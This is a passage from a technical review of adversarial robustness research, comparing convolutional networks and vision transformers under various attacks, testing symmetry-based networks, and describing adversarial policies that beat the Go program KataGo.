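Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of scale more systematically. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss to a formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

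N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

With good synthetic images, the best use of additional compute is to increase network size (N) and dataset size (D) at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total compute, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights. A larger training run produced the 73.71% in the table.

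The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then available. The ceiling seems to come partly from the threat model. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 examine the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network misclassified. They judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or drawn a different one, and no architecture can be expected to recover the original label from such an image. If people correctly labeled every image that the network did, their average accuracy would be 90.46%.

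Below that ceiling, a different architecture could still change how quickly robustness improves with scale. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better architectures and training algorithms for this reason. However, they fitted their scaling law only to WideResNets, so it does not show whether transformers would improve faster.

### Training recipes that reverse the ranking

ImageNet has enough images for transformers to compete with convolutional networks, but transformers are sensitive to the training recipe. The usual recipe includes heavy data augmentation, partly to make up for their weaker spatial assumptions. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) first combined this recipe with adversarial training on XCiT-S12, a transformer with attention between channels. The model reached 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, well below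 the 35.51% of a ResNet-50 with GELU that Bai and colleagues had trained.

They then changed the recipe in three steps. Gradually enlarging the training perturbations over the first ten epochs gave 29.36%. Removing the heavy augmentation gave 38.78%, and a tenfold increase in weight decay, which penalises large weights, gave 41.78%. The transformer went from 7 points behind the ResNet to 6 points ahead with no change to its architecture. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because the gradient-free Square Attack broke none of the images that survived the other attacks.

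The new recipe also worked for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network of similar size. Its accuracy rose to 44.44%, ahead of XCiT-S12, from 0.08% under the old recipe, when its training had collapsed.

Heavy augmentation can help if adversarial training starts from a network that has already learned to classify clean images. When Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) started this way in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%, whereas training a ConvNeXt with it from random weights failed. Their complete recipe, which also included longer training, raised robust accuracy from 37.1% to 48.6% for ConvNeXt-T and from 31.8% to 44.0% for a plain ViT-S.

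These gains of about 12 points are larger than most differences between modern architectures of similar size, which supports Pinto and colleagues' objection to matched recipes.

### Replacing attention with convolution

Singh and colleagues included Isotropic ConvNeXt, which helps separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of a transformer's design. Like a ViT, it cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and passes them through a series of identical blocks, but these blocks use convolution instead of attention. The researchers also varied the stem, the first part of the network. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, while a convolutional stem reduces the resolution in several steps with overlapping filters.

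All the networks in the table were trained for 300 epochs against max-norm attacks. The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations limited in other norms, which were not used in training.

| Network | Stem | No attack | Max norm, 4/255 | Euclidean norm, 2 | ℓ1 norm, 75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | Patch | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
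| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 70.2% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

With patch stems, replacing attention with convolution changed robust accuracy by less than a point under all three norms. With convolutional stems, robust accuracy was 2.2 points higher with attention under the norm used in training. The convolutional stem mattered more for the ViT, adding 4.1 points under that norm and over 11 under each of the others.

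Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, which tested 55 ImageNet models, including adversarially trained versions of several architectures. Three of the adversarially trained models had about 84 million weights each. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, ViT-B kept 49.7% accuracy, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B 56.8% and the transformer Swin-B 57.3%. With only 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the half-point gap between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B is too small to show which is more robust. The 7.6-point gap between the two transformers is much larger than sampling error.

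Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute Swin's success to combining attention with a hierarchy that lowers the resolution in stages. ConvNeXt has such a hierarchy but no attention and does nearly as well, so the hierarchy is the more likely cause. Training details mattered about as much as the choice between Swin and ViT. Augmentation, softened labels and averaging the weights over time raised a smaller Swin from 48.7% to 55.6%.

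Smaller design choices within a convolutional network can also add several percentage points of robust accuracy. Peng and colleagues tested changes to a ResNet-50 while keeping its size at about 26 million weights. A stem with separate four-pixel patches gave 31.68% accuracy under PGD. Moving the same filters one pixel at a time, so that they overlapped, raised this to 33.20%. Replacing ReLU with the smooth activation function SiLU raised the original network's accuracy from 30.59% to 34.07%. Networks deeper and narrower than the ResNet-50 also did better, up to a point. Combining such changes raised the accuracy of a larger ResNet-101 under AutoAttack from 39.78% to 46.26%.

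Adversarial training affected average-case performance differently across architectures. Liu, Dong and colleagues averaged each model's scores on ten test sets without adversarial perturbations, most of them with shifted images. Adversarial training lowered this average from 49.3 to 42.9 for ConvNeXt-B and from 46.7 to 42.0 for Swin-B, but raised it from 35.8 to 39.1 for ViT-B. The researchers suggest that adversarial examples served as extra augmentation for the ViT. Ordinary pre-training on more images raised ViT-B's average much more, to 51.9.

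### Attacks that the networks did not train against

An ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of all the changes rather than to each one, so the adversary can make large changes to a few pixels. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. Under a max-norm limit of 8/255, the changes can add up to about 96, but no value can move by more than about 0.03. Under an ℓ1 limit of 40, the adversary can change 40 values from 0 to 1. Each adversary can produce images that the other can't, so a network that resists one may not resist the other.

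Liu, Tang and colleagues trained their 20 networks only against max-norm attacks, but also tested them against attacks with other limits. The table shows some of the results, including those for three versions of PVTv2, a hierarchical transformer, with different patch sizes. The last column shows the share of images that a network classified correctly under every attack.

| Network | No attack | Max norm, 8/255 (AutoAttack) | Euclidean norm, 1.5 (PGD) | ℓ1 norm, 40 (PGD) | All attacks |
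| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 87.92% | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 14.32% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 84.30% | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 25.32% |
| CvT (transformer with convolution) | 73.76% | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% | 8.76% |
| PVTv2, 4-pixel patches | 75.99% | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| PVTv2, 2-pixel patches | 83.80% | 44.04% | 32.49% | 39.63% | 31.16% |
| PVTv2, 1-pixel patches | 87.50% | 46.58% | 23.47% | 24.76% | 21.10% |

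The standard PVTv2 (four-pixel patches) is 7 points less accurate than the ResNet against the attack used in training, but 30 points more accurate under the ℓ1 limit. Against an adversary who may use any of the three norms, PVTv2 is correct more than twice as often as the ResNet. The ResNet is the better choice if only max-norm changes are possible. However, both networks keep about half of their clean accuracy under max-norm attack, so the ResNet's lead largely reflects its higher accuracy on clean images.

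Patch size alone causes much of this trade-off. Reducing PVTv2's patches from four pixels to one raised its accuracy on the attack used in training by 8 points and lowered its ℓ1 accuracy by 21 points. Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that small patches make a transformer more local, like a convolutional network, and so more likely to overfit to the training attack. Even with one-pixel patches, PVTv2 was somewhat more robust than the ResNet on every norm tested, at nearly equal clean accuracy. The difference was slight on the trained norm and 9 points under the ℓ1 limit.

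Attention seems to explain less of the difference. VGG, an old, purely convolutional design, was far more robust to ℓ1 attacks than CvT, which uses attention. Liu, Tang and colleagues also built versions of CoAtNet, a hybrid network, with convolution or attention in the last three stages. Accuracy under all attacks was 27.64% with convolution throughout and 30.30% with attention in those stages. They argue that attention helps by producing sparser weights, with more of them close to zero. But when they trained a ResNet to have sparser weights, its robustness rose by only about 2 points, so sparsity can't account for most of the gap.

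The ℓ1 and Euclidean figures are also less certain than the max-norm ones because they were measured with PGD. Under the max norm, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of both PVTv2 and the ResNet by more than 8 points.

Singh and colleagues used AutoAttack for all three norms on ImageNet and found a similar pattern. They retested Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S, which were almost equally robust on the trained norm. Accuracy under attack was 18.16% for the ResNet and 41.40% for the ViT under the Euclidean limit, and 3.90% and 21.82% under the ℓ1 limit. The difference was smaller for larger networks with convolutional stems. ConvNeXt-B was 1.5 points more accurate than ViT-B on the trained norm, but 7.2 points less accurate under the Euclidean limit and 8.7 points less accurate under the ℓ1 limit.

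Training can shift vulnerability between norms in the same way. Compared with the lighter recipe from Debenedetti and colleagues, Singh and colleagues' recipe raised the score of ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem by 4.2 points on the trained norm but lowered it by about 7 points on each of the other two. A gap between two architectures on unseen attacks may therefore depend partly on their training recipes.

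The convolutional stem is the clearest case of an architectural change that reduced vulnerability rather than shifting it from one norm to another. In all three small ImageNet networks, it improved robust accuracy on every norm tested and slightly raised clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues could not explain why it helped so much on norms not used in training. The benefit was much smaller in networks with about 87 million weights. After 50 epochs of training, the stem improved their ℓ2 accuracy by only about 2 points, and it lowered ViT-B's ℓ1 accuracy by 1.9 points.

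An architecture with poor robustness to an unseen norm can still learn to resist it through training. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained networks directly against Euclidean changes of length up to 3, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T was again ahead, with 41.44% robust accuracy, compared with 39.94% for the transformer XCiT-S12 and 36.20% for the transformer DeiT-S. Transformers' advantage on unseen norms therefore matters mainly when the defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

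### What the leaderboards show

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 73.71% robust accuracy. A WideResNet-70-16 led the CIFAR-100 leaderboard with 42.66%. The highest-ranked transformer on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was an XCiT-L12, in 44th place with 57.58%.

Convolutional networks and transformers both rank near the top for robustness on ImageNet. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the 24 highest-ranked models in February 2025 included the transformer Swin-L, the convolutional ConvNeXt-L, smaller versions of both and three models built on them. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L were also the most robust models that Liu, Dong and colleagues tested, at 62.3% and 60.1%.

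The best WideResNet scored 16 points higher than the best transformer on CIFAR-10, but the two models had different training data, so the gap does not measure the effect of architecture. The WideResNet trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the transformer, an XCiT, trained on ImageNet before being adapted to CIFAR-10. The XCiT scored slightly higher than a WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data (57.14%) and slightly lower than a ResNet with only 18 layers trained on 100 million synthetic images (58.50%).

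The *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard is meant to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models, so contributors can choose their own data, network size and training method. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes recent records to extra images on CIFAR-10 and to larger models on ImageNet. An architecture's popularity also affects the rankings. Researchers have tuned adversarial training on WideResNets for years, and Bartoldson and colleagues chose the design partly because it was already widely used for this problem.

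AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of unusual architectures. Further attacks have lowered the leaderboard scores of ordinary WideResNets by less than 0.2 points. But adversarial images made for a related model lowered the score of a network with a block based on differential equations from 71.28% to 64.20%. Another entry modified the leading WideResNet by adding a step that removes small variations in its internal values. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the added step lowered this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score.

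## Experiments that vary how much symmetry a network has

Convolutional networks and transformers differ in many ways, so a gap in robustness between them rarely has one clear cause. A cleaner experiment varies only the amount of symmetry in a network and attacks the network at each setting. The experiments that come closest to this have conflicting results. Two groups found that networks with more shift or rotation symmetry were easier to fool with small pixel changes, while a third reports that rotation symmetry made a network almost as robust as adversarial training does.

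### Adjusting shift invariance on MNIST

Singla and colleagues built a network whose shift invariance they could adjust. It has one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters, each 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is an ordinary fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding extends the image with pixels copied from the opposite edge, so each filter fits in more positions. With 27 pixels of padding, these positions include every circular shift of the image exactly once, which makes the network exactly shift-invariant. The filters have the same number of weights at every setting.

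The table gives the consistency of each network's labels under random shifts.

| Padding (pixels) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | 18.06% | 18.08% | 15.13% | 21.67% | 29.83% | 38.40% | 71.45% | 97.80% |

The more shift-invariant networks kept less accuracy under PGD, with either a max-norm or a Euclidean limit. Consistency hardly changes until the padding exceeds 12 pixels, so the experiment mostly compares a few clearly invariant networks with several that are barely invariant.

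This is the best-controlled evidence that shift invariance itself reduces robustness, but it relies on a fairly weak attack. PGD took ten steps from a single random start, each a fifth of the perturbation limit, so it could reach the edge of the permitted range. But averaging a filter's responses over hundreds of positions can change the scale of the class scores, and large scores can mask gradients. If masking made the less invariant networks seem more robust, the ranking would look the same. Running AutoAttack could test for this, and it takes little compute on networks this small.

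The robustness also came with much worse average-case performance. In a related test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), fully connected networks were more robust than fully shift-invariant ones with similar clean accuracy, especially against large changes. But the fully connected networks gave randomly shifted images the same label as the originals only 16% to 21% of the time, so an adversary who can shift images could easily fool them.

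### Larger networks

Singla and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in practical networks. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, five ResNets had a consistency above 75%, compared with 34.79% for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 29.18% for a fully connected network with sparse weights. The two less consistent networks had lower clean accuracy but lost it more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the most robust of the convolutional networks and the least consistent, at 78.11% compared with more than 85% for the others.

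Besides differing in shift invariance, AlexNet is shallower and less accurate than a ResNet, and it ends in large fully connected layers. Singla and colleagues could not rule out these other differences as explanations for AlexNet's greater robustness. They did rule out batch normalisation (a layer that rescales a network's internal values), because AlexNet was also far more robust than VGG networks without it.

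The comparison with vision transformers has the same problem. Two ViTs had lower consistency (78.06% and 83.51%) than two ResNets pre-trained on the same data (87.23% and 88.31%), and the ViTs were much more robust under PGD. But PGD can overstate the robustness of transformers, as it did for Swin in Shao and colleagues' tests.

A fairer test would attack the same ResNet with and without adaptive polyphase sampling. This method makes the network exactly shift invariant without adding weights, so the two versions would differ in little else.

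### Data on which convolution helps

Shift invariance does not always reduce robustness. Singla and colleagues made two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. In one, every signal is a random vector at right angles to all the others. In the other, the signals are sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the changes that made each network misclassify signals.

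| Data | Network | 50 signals per class | 100 signals per class | 200 signals per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors | Convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

With 50 signals per class, convolution made the network about three times as fragile on the random vectors and twice as robust on the waves. The difference lies in what shifting does to each kind of signal. The shifted copies of a single random vector point in all 2,000 dimensions, so a shift-invariant network has to give one label to a far more complicated set than the 50 signals it trained on. Shifting a wave by s only mixes it with the other wave of the same frequency:

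sin(2πk(x + s)) = cos(2πks) · sin(2πkx) + sin(2πks) · cos(2πkx)

Both waves on the right already belong to the same class, so the shifted copies add no new dimensions.

Singla and colleagues suspected that the number of dimensions matters only because increasing it tends to reduce the margin of the best linear classifier. To test this, they gave all the signals in a class a shared component of size p, which guarantees a margin that grows with p. At p = 0, the average distance for a fully connected network fell from 0.106 with 50 signals per class to 0.060 with 200. At p = 0.3, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170, so adding dimensions did little harm once the margin was large.

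That explanation doesn't work for the waves, though. Every wave averages zero, and a shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the mean, so it has no margin on this dataset. Yet the convolutional network was the more robust of the two, so it must have used something nonlinear, such as the strength of each frequency. A symmetry can evidently help when the data have simple orbits and the network can represent a feature that separates those orbits. Shifted copies of photographs probably behave more like those of the random vectors than those of the waves.

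### Rotation-equivariant networks against rotations

In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) compared a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a G-CNN version of it that is equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. They adjusted the number of filters so that both networks had 2.6 million weights. Some attacks rotated images by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction, and others bent the images locally.

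| Attack on CIFAR-10 images | Success against ResNet | Success against G-CNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 77.9% | 52.1% |
| Shift | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Rotation and shift | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| Local bending | 83.4% | 83.1% |

The G-CNN resisted rotations better, but its built-in guarantee doesn't explain this, because a 10-degree rotation is not in its symmetry group. The improvement against shifts was nearly as large, although both networks already had the shift symmetry of convolution. The G-CNN also made fewer errors on clean images (6.1% against 8.9%), so it may have been a better classifier overall. On MNIST, a harmonic network did worst against rotations, even though it is equivariant to rotations by any angle. Rotations fooled it 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for an ordinary convolutional network and 0.9% for a G-CNN.

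Dumont and colleagues averaged these success rates over a grid of rotations or shifts, so the rates are not worst-case figures. If every image failed at exactly one of 20 rotations, the average success rate would be 5%, but an adversary who could choose the rotation would succeed on every image. Trying a whole grid is still better than relying on gradient methods. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that gradient methods don't reliably identify the most damaging rotation or shift.

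The CIFAR-10 rates are also strangely high for such small movements. On ImageNet, rotations fooled a ResNet only 6.5% of the time and a rotation-equivariant network 5.4%. Dumont and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of the attacks succeeded on any picture of a bird, and concluded that the CIFAR-10 ResNet had learned especially stable features for birds. The network may instead have labelled almost every transformed image "bird". It would then be wrong on nine of the ten classes, so about 90% of attacks would succeed, and small rotations would do as much harm as large ones. The measured success rates were 88.8% for shifts and 88.4% for combined attacks, and the correlation between the rotation angle and an attack's success was only 0.07. If the network did label almost everything "bird", a fault in preparing the transformed images may have caused much of the damage, and the drop from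 77.9% to 52.1% is weak evidence about symmetry.

Dumont and colleagues also tried two pixel attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, which fooled nearly every network on nearly every image. They concluded that rotation equivariance adds no significant robustness to such attacks. This is reasonable for FGSM, but DeepFool keeps enlarging the change until the label flips, so it should succeed against any network, and the length of the change is more informative than the success rate.

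### Training for rotations and against pixel attacks

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary convolutional networks and their G-CNN versions on images rotated by random angles, widening the range in steps from 0 to 180 degrees either way. Wider ranges made the networks more invariant to rotation and less robust to PGD attacks on upright images. A CIFAR-10 network trained on all rotations changed more than half of its answers when PGD could change each pixel by at most 2/255. The G-CNNs showed the same decline in robustness.

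According to the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, as an ordinary MNIST network was trained with more rotations, the average distance to its decision boundary, estimated with DeepFool, fell from about 5 to below 4, and its accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.3 fell from about 65% to 20%. The 65% is surprisingly high for a network without adversarial training, so the attack may have missed some adversarial images.

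Kamath and colleagues found that learning to ignore rotations can bring a network's decision boundary closer to the inputs, even when the network starts from a rotation-equivariant design. Because they varied the training data and not the architecture, their result does not show that the equivariant layers themselves reduce robustness.

Conversely, adversarial training against larger pixel changes made networks less invariant to rotation. When Kamath and colleagues trained a network adversarially and then retrained it on rotated images, its accuracy under PGD fell to zero. The table below shows results for ordinary convolutional networks trained both ways at once on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255. The last column divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy.

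| Network and adversarial training method | Rotations in training | No attack | PGD | Correct images that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, standard | None | 80.08% | 44.88% | 56% |
| VGG16, standard | All angles | 54.60% | 32.79% | 60% |
| ResNet-18, standard | None | 83.72% | 47.67% | 57% |
| ResNet-18, standard | All angles | 65.30% | 38.00% | 58% |
| VGG16, TRADES | None | 79.35% | 46.90% | 59% |
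| VGG16, TRADES | All angles | 62.38% | 29.93% | 48% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | None | 81.83% | 50.92% | 62% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | All angles | 68.15% | 36.13% | 53% |

Adding rotations lowered robust accuracy by 10 to 17 points in every pair. With standard adversarial training, the whole loss came from lower clean accuracy, and correctly classified images were no easier to fool than before. With TRADES, correctly classified images did become easier to fool. Kamath and colleagues checked the two standard VGG16 results with up to 100 PGD steps, which lowered robust accuracy by less than two points, but they did not use AutoAttack.

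Some of the conflict comes from how the networks were trained. Kamath and colleagues got better results by gradually increasing both the range of rotations and the strength of the attack. A VGG16 that had already learned rotations and was then trained this way reached 37.16% accuracy under PGD and 63.04% on randomly rotated images, compared with 32.79% and 53.69% for the simple combination in the table. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* avoids the conflict in training by restoring equivariance on attacked images at test time.

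Kamath and colleagues also proved a trade-off in a simple statistical task. Each input has one strong feature x₀, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are weak, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of size 2/√d whose sign depends on the label. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but a classifier that combines all of them can be at least 97% accurate. A "rotation" cycles the weak features and leaves x₀ in place, like the centre pixel of an image.

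The adversary may change each feature by 4/√d. This is enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other, but not to flip x₀. For any classifier,

accuracy under attack ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) · accuracy on rotated inputs

If p is 0.6 and the classifier is right on 97% of rotated inputs, it can be right on at most 35% of attacked ones.

In this task, a perfectly invariant classifier can also be the most robust one. A classifier that outputs only the sign of x₀ is perfectly invariant, because rotation never changes its output. Its accuracy under attack is p, and by the same bound no classifier can do better. The formula therefore describes a tradeoff between robustness and the extra accuracy that the weak features provide, rather than between robustness and invariance.

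*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a trade-off between robustness to small pixel changes and robustness to spatial shifts, in a task where shifts affect the strong feature. An adversary who shifts the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move that feature to any of 49 positions, hiding it among the weak features. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can resist small pixel changes and still fail against these shifts.

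### A G-CNN that rivals adversarial training

Results that Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 suggest the opposite. To test their theory, they built a ten-layer network in which every convolutional layer is equivariant to 90-degree rotations, and trained it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The table compares its accuracy under PGD with that of an adversarially trained convolutional network and that of an ordinary ten-layer network. The figure for the ordinary network comes from Wang and colleagues' conference slides.

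| Limit per pixel | Ordinary CNN | G-CNN, no adversarial training | CNN with adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11.0% | 64.96% | 67.0% |
| 0.03 | not reported | 52.37% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.14% | 37.80% | 42.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.00% | 12.46% | not reported |

This result would be remarkable because a limit of 0.03 is just below the usual 8/255, at which ordinarily trained networks lose all their accuracy. It also conflicts with the finding by Dumont and colleagues that their CIFAR-10 G-CNN was not significantly more robust to FGSM.

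Wang and colleagues tested only with FGSM and PGD, and did not report the number of PGD steps, the step size or the number of restarts. These settings can determine the measured robustness. With a limit of 0.03, for example, ten steps of 0.001 would move each pixel by at most a third of the permitted distance. The attack may have been weak, because their adversarially trained network kept 54.0% accuracy at 0.03, whereas at 8/255 the VGG16 of Kamath and colleagues kept 44.88% and Mądry and colleagues' much larger network kept 46%. A plain convolutional network is unlikely to beat both by 8 points or more against an equally strong PGD attack.

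PGD did more damage than the one-step FGSM at every perturbation limit, so one common sign of gradient masking is absent. Masking is still possible, and nobody appears to have published a test of these networks with AutoAttack.

Other results in the paper make rotation symmetry a doubtful explanation for the gain. Wang and colleagues' main designs mix ordinary and equivariant convolutions. The most successful ones keep an ordinary convolutional branch and add a rotation-equivariant branch, a scale-equivariant branch or both. On CIFAR-100, with a limit of 0.01, accuracy under PGD was:

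- 2.49% for the ordinary network
- 24.72% with the rotation branch
- 21.34% with the scale branch
- 29.62% with both

The scale branch has no rotation symmetry, yet it gave most of the same improvement. It resizes the image several times with interpolation, which can blur fine detail. The improvement could come from something other than symmetry, such as smoothing, extra branches or the scale of the class scores.

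Wang and colleagues also attacked images from CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and other corruptions. The network with both branches did worse than the ordinary one on all 19 kinds of corruption. At a limit of 0.01, its average accuracy was 2.95%, compared with 7.28% for the ordinary network and 13.59% for the one with only the rotation branch. Its accuracy on brightened images was 8.38%, while a ten-layer version kept 64.82% on clean images under PGD at the same limit, according to the slides. These two figures may not be directly comparable, because the paper does not name the attack or the network depth for the corrupted images. Still, a network with truly wide margins should not lose its advantage when the images get brighter.

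In *Equivariant Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, Pandya, Patel and colleagues also found that G-CNNs were more robust than ordinary networks when classifying images of galaxies. They tested with random noise and single-pixel attacks, neither of which measures resistance to small changes across the whole image.

### What the theorems leave open

Wang and colleagues support their results with two theorems. The first concerns equal steepness across an orbit, which does not make the steepness small. Its proof also equates the steepest gradient anywhere near the orbit with the gradient at the original image. Symmetry does not justify this step, because it relates an image only to its rotated copies, and adversarial images lie near the orbit but not on it.

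The paper estimates a safe distance with CLEVER, which divides the top class's lead by an estimate of the steepest nearby gradient. If the lead is 2 and the steepest gradient found is 4, the estimated safe distance is 0.5. This estimate is not a certificate, because CLEVER can miss a steeper gradient. If a gradient of 40 exists nearby, the guaranteed safe distance is only 0.05.

In their second theorem, Wang and colleagues split a small change to an image into a part along the orbit and a part at right angles to it, and state that the network's gradient varies much less along the orbit. This split requires the orbit to have a direction. The orbit of an image under quarter turns is four separate points, so no small change lies along it and every adversarial change counts as being at right angles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equivariant networks remain susceptible to changes at right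 angles to the orbit, and their proof doesn't limit the harm these can do.

Invariance to all rotation angles would make little difference here. An image's orbit would then be a curve, so the adversary would lose only one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions. By the random-subspace formula of Fawzi and colleagues, the adversary would need a change about √(3072/3071) times as long, an increase of less than 0.02%.

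The conflicting experiments also involve symmetries of very different sizes. Quarter turns restrict a linear classifier far less than circular shifts do, so rotation symmetry could reduce robustness much less than shift symmetry does. But a smaller reduction does not explain a gain of more than 50 points.

### Testing the disagreement

The quickest test is to run AutoAttack at 8/255 on Wang and colleagues' fully equivariant G-CNN and on the ordinary network. If the G-CNN's accuracy falls nearly to zero, the conflict disappears. A careful tester would also rescale the class scores before computing gradients and try adversarial images made for a second G-CNN, which should share the first one's weaknesses.

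If a large advantage remains, the next step is to find its cause. One control would replace the four rotated copies of each filter with four independently learned filters and average their responses in the same way. A second would have the same number of weights as the G-CNN. If the controls are just as robust, rotation symmetry is not the cause. Each network should also undergo adversarial training, because an advantage that disappears under it would have little practical use.

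The same test should include rotations, and count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every angle on a grid. Dumont and colleagues averaged over angles, and Kamath and colleagues used random ones, so neither group measured accuracy against an adversary who picks the angle. Testing the same networks against both rotations and pixel changes would show whether a G-CNN that becomes more robust to rotations also becomes more robust to pixel changes, or less.

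## Board-game programs against opponents trained to beat them

Researchers who test image networks have to limit what the adversary may change, and the ranking of two networks often depends on that limit. In a board game, the rules set the limit, because the adversary is the opponent and may play any legal move. A program's worst-case performance is therefore its result against the opponent that exploits it best. Go is an especially useful test because the strongest programs play far better than any person, so a lack of general skill can't explain their defeats.

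### How a program loses a ring of stones

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points directly next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group removes the whole group from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

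A cyclic attack starts with a small group of the attacker's stones, which the victim surrounds with stones that form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually takes away its liberties. For much of this time the victim could escape by capturing the small group inside, and Tseng and colleagues report that human amateurs defend correctly almost every time. The program instead plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker fills the last liberty and captures the ring.

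### How the attacker learned

Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered this attack by training a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). KataGo's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates who will win. Its search uses these outputs to explore likely continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits per move make the program stronger.

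KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacker trained similarly, but against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. Its search also used KataGo's network, rather than the attacker's, to choose moves on KataGo's turns. This method builds on attacks on simulated robots. It requires the ability to run KataGo's network on any position but not access to its weights or gradients, so gradient masking offers no protection against it.

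A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has trouble learning from those games. The researchers started the attacker against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones each time its win rate passed a threshold. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training this attacker took only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and repeated the training, and the second attacker learned the cyclic attack.

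The cyclic attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the modified KataGo playing without search. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 95.7% of games against the modified version and 97% against the original. Even at 10 million visits, it won 72%. Yet the attacker loses to most amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

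### A counting rule that fails on rings

The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against. Its creators reported these figures in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should have won no games. In the same discussion, KataGo's developer, David Wu, reported that both programs and a third, MiniGo, badly misjudged rings in test positions. All of them used convolutional networks, and Wu suggested how convolution could cause the error.

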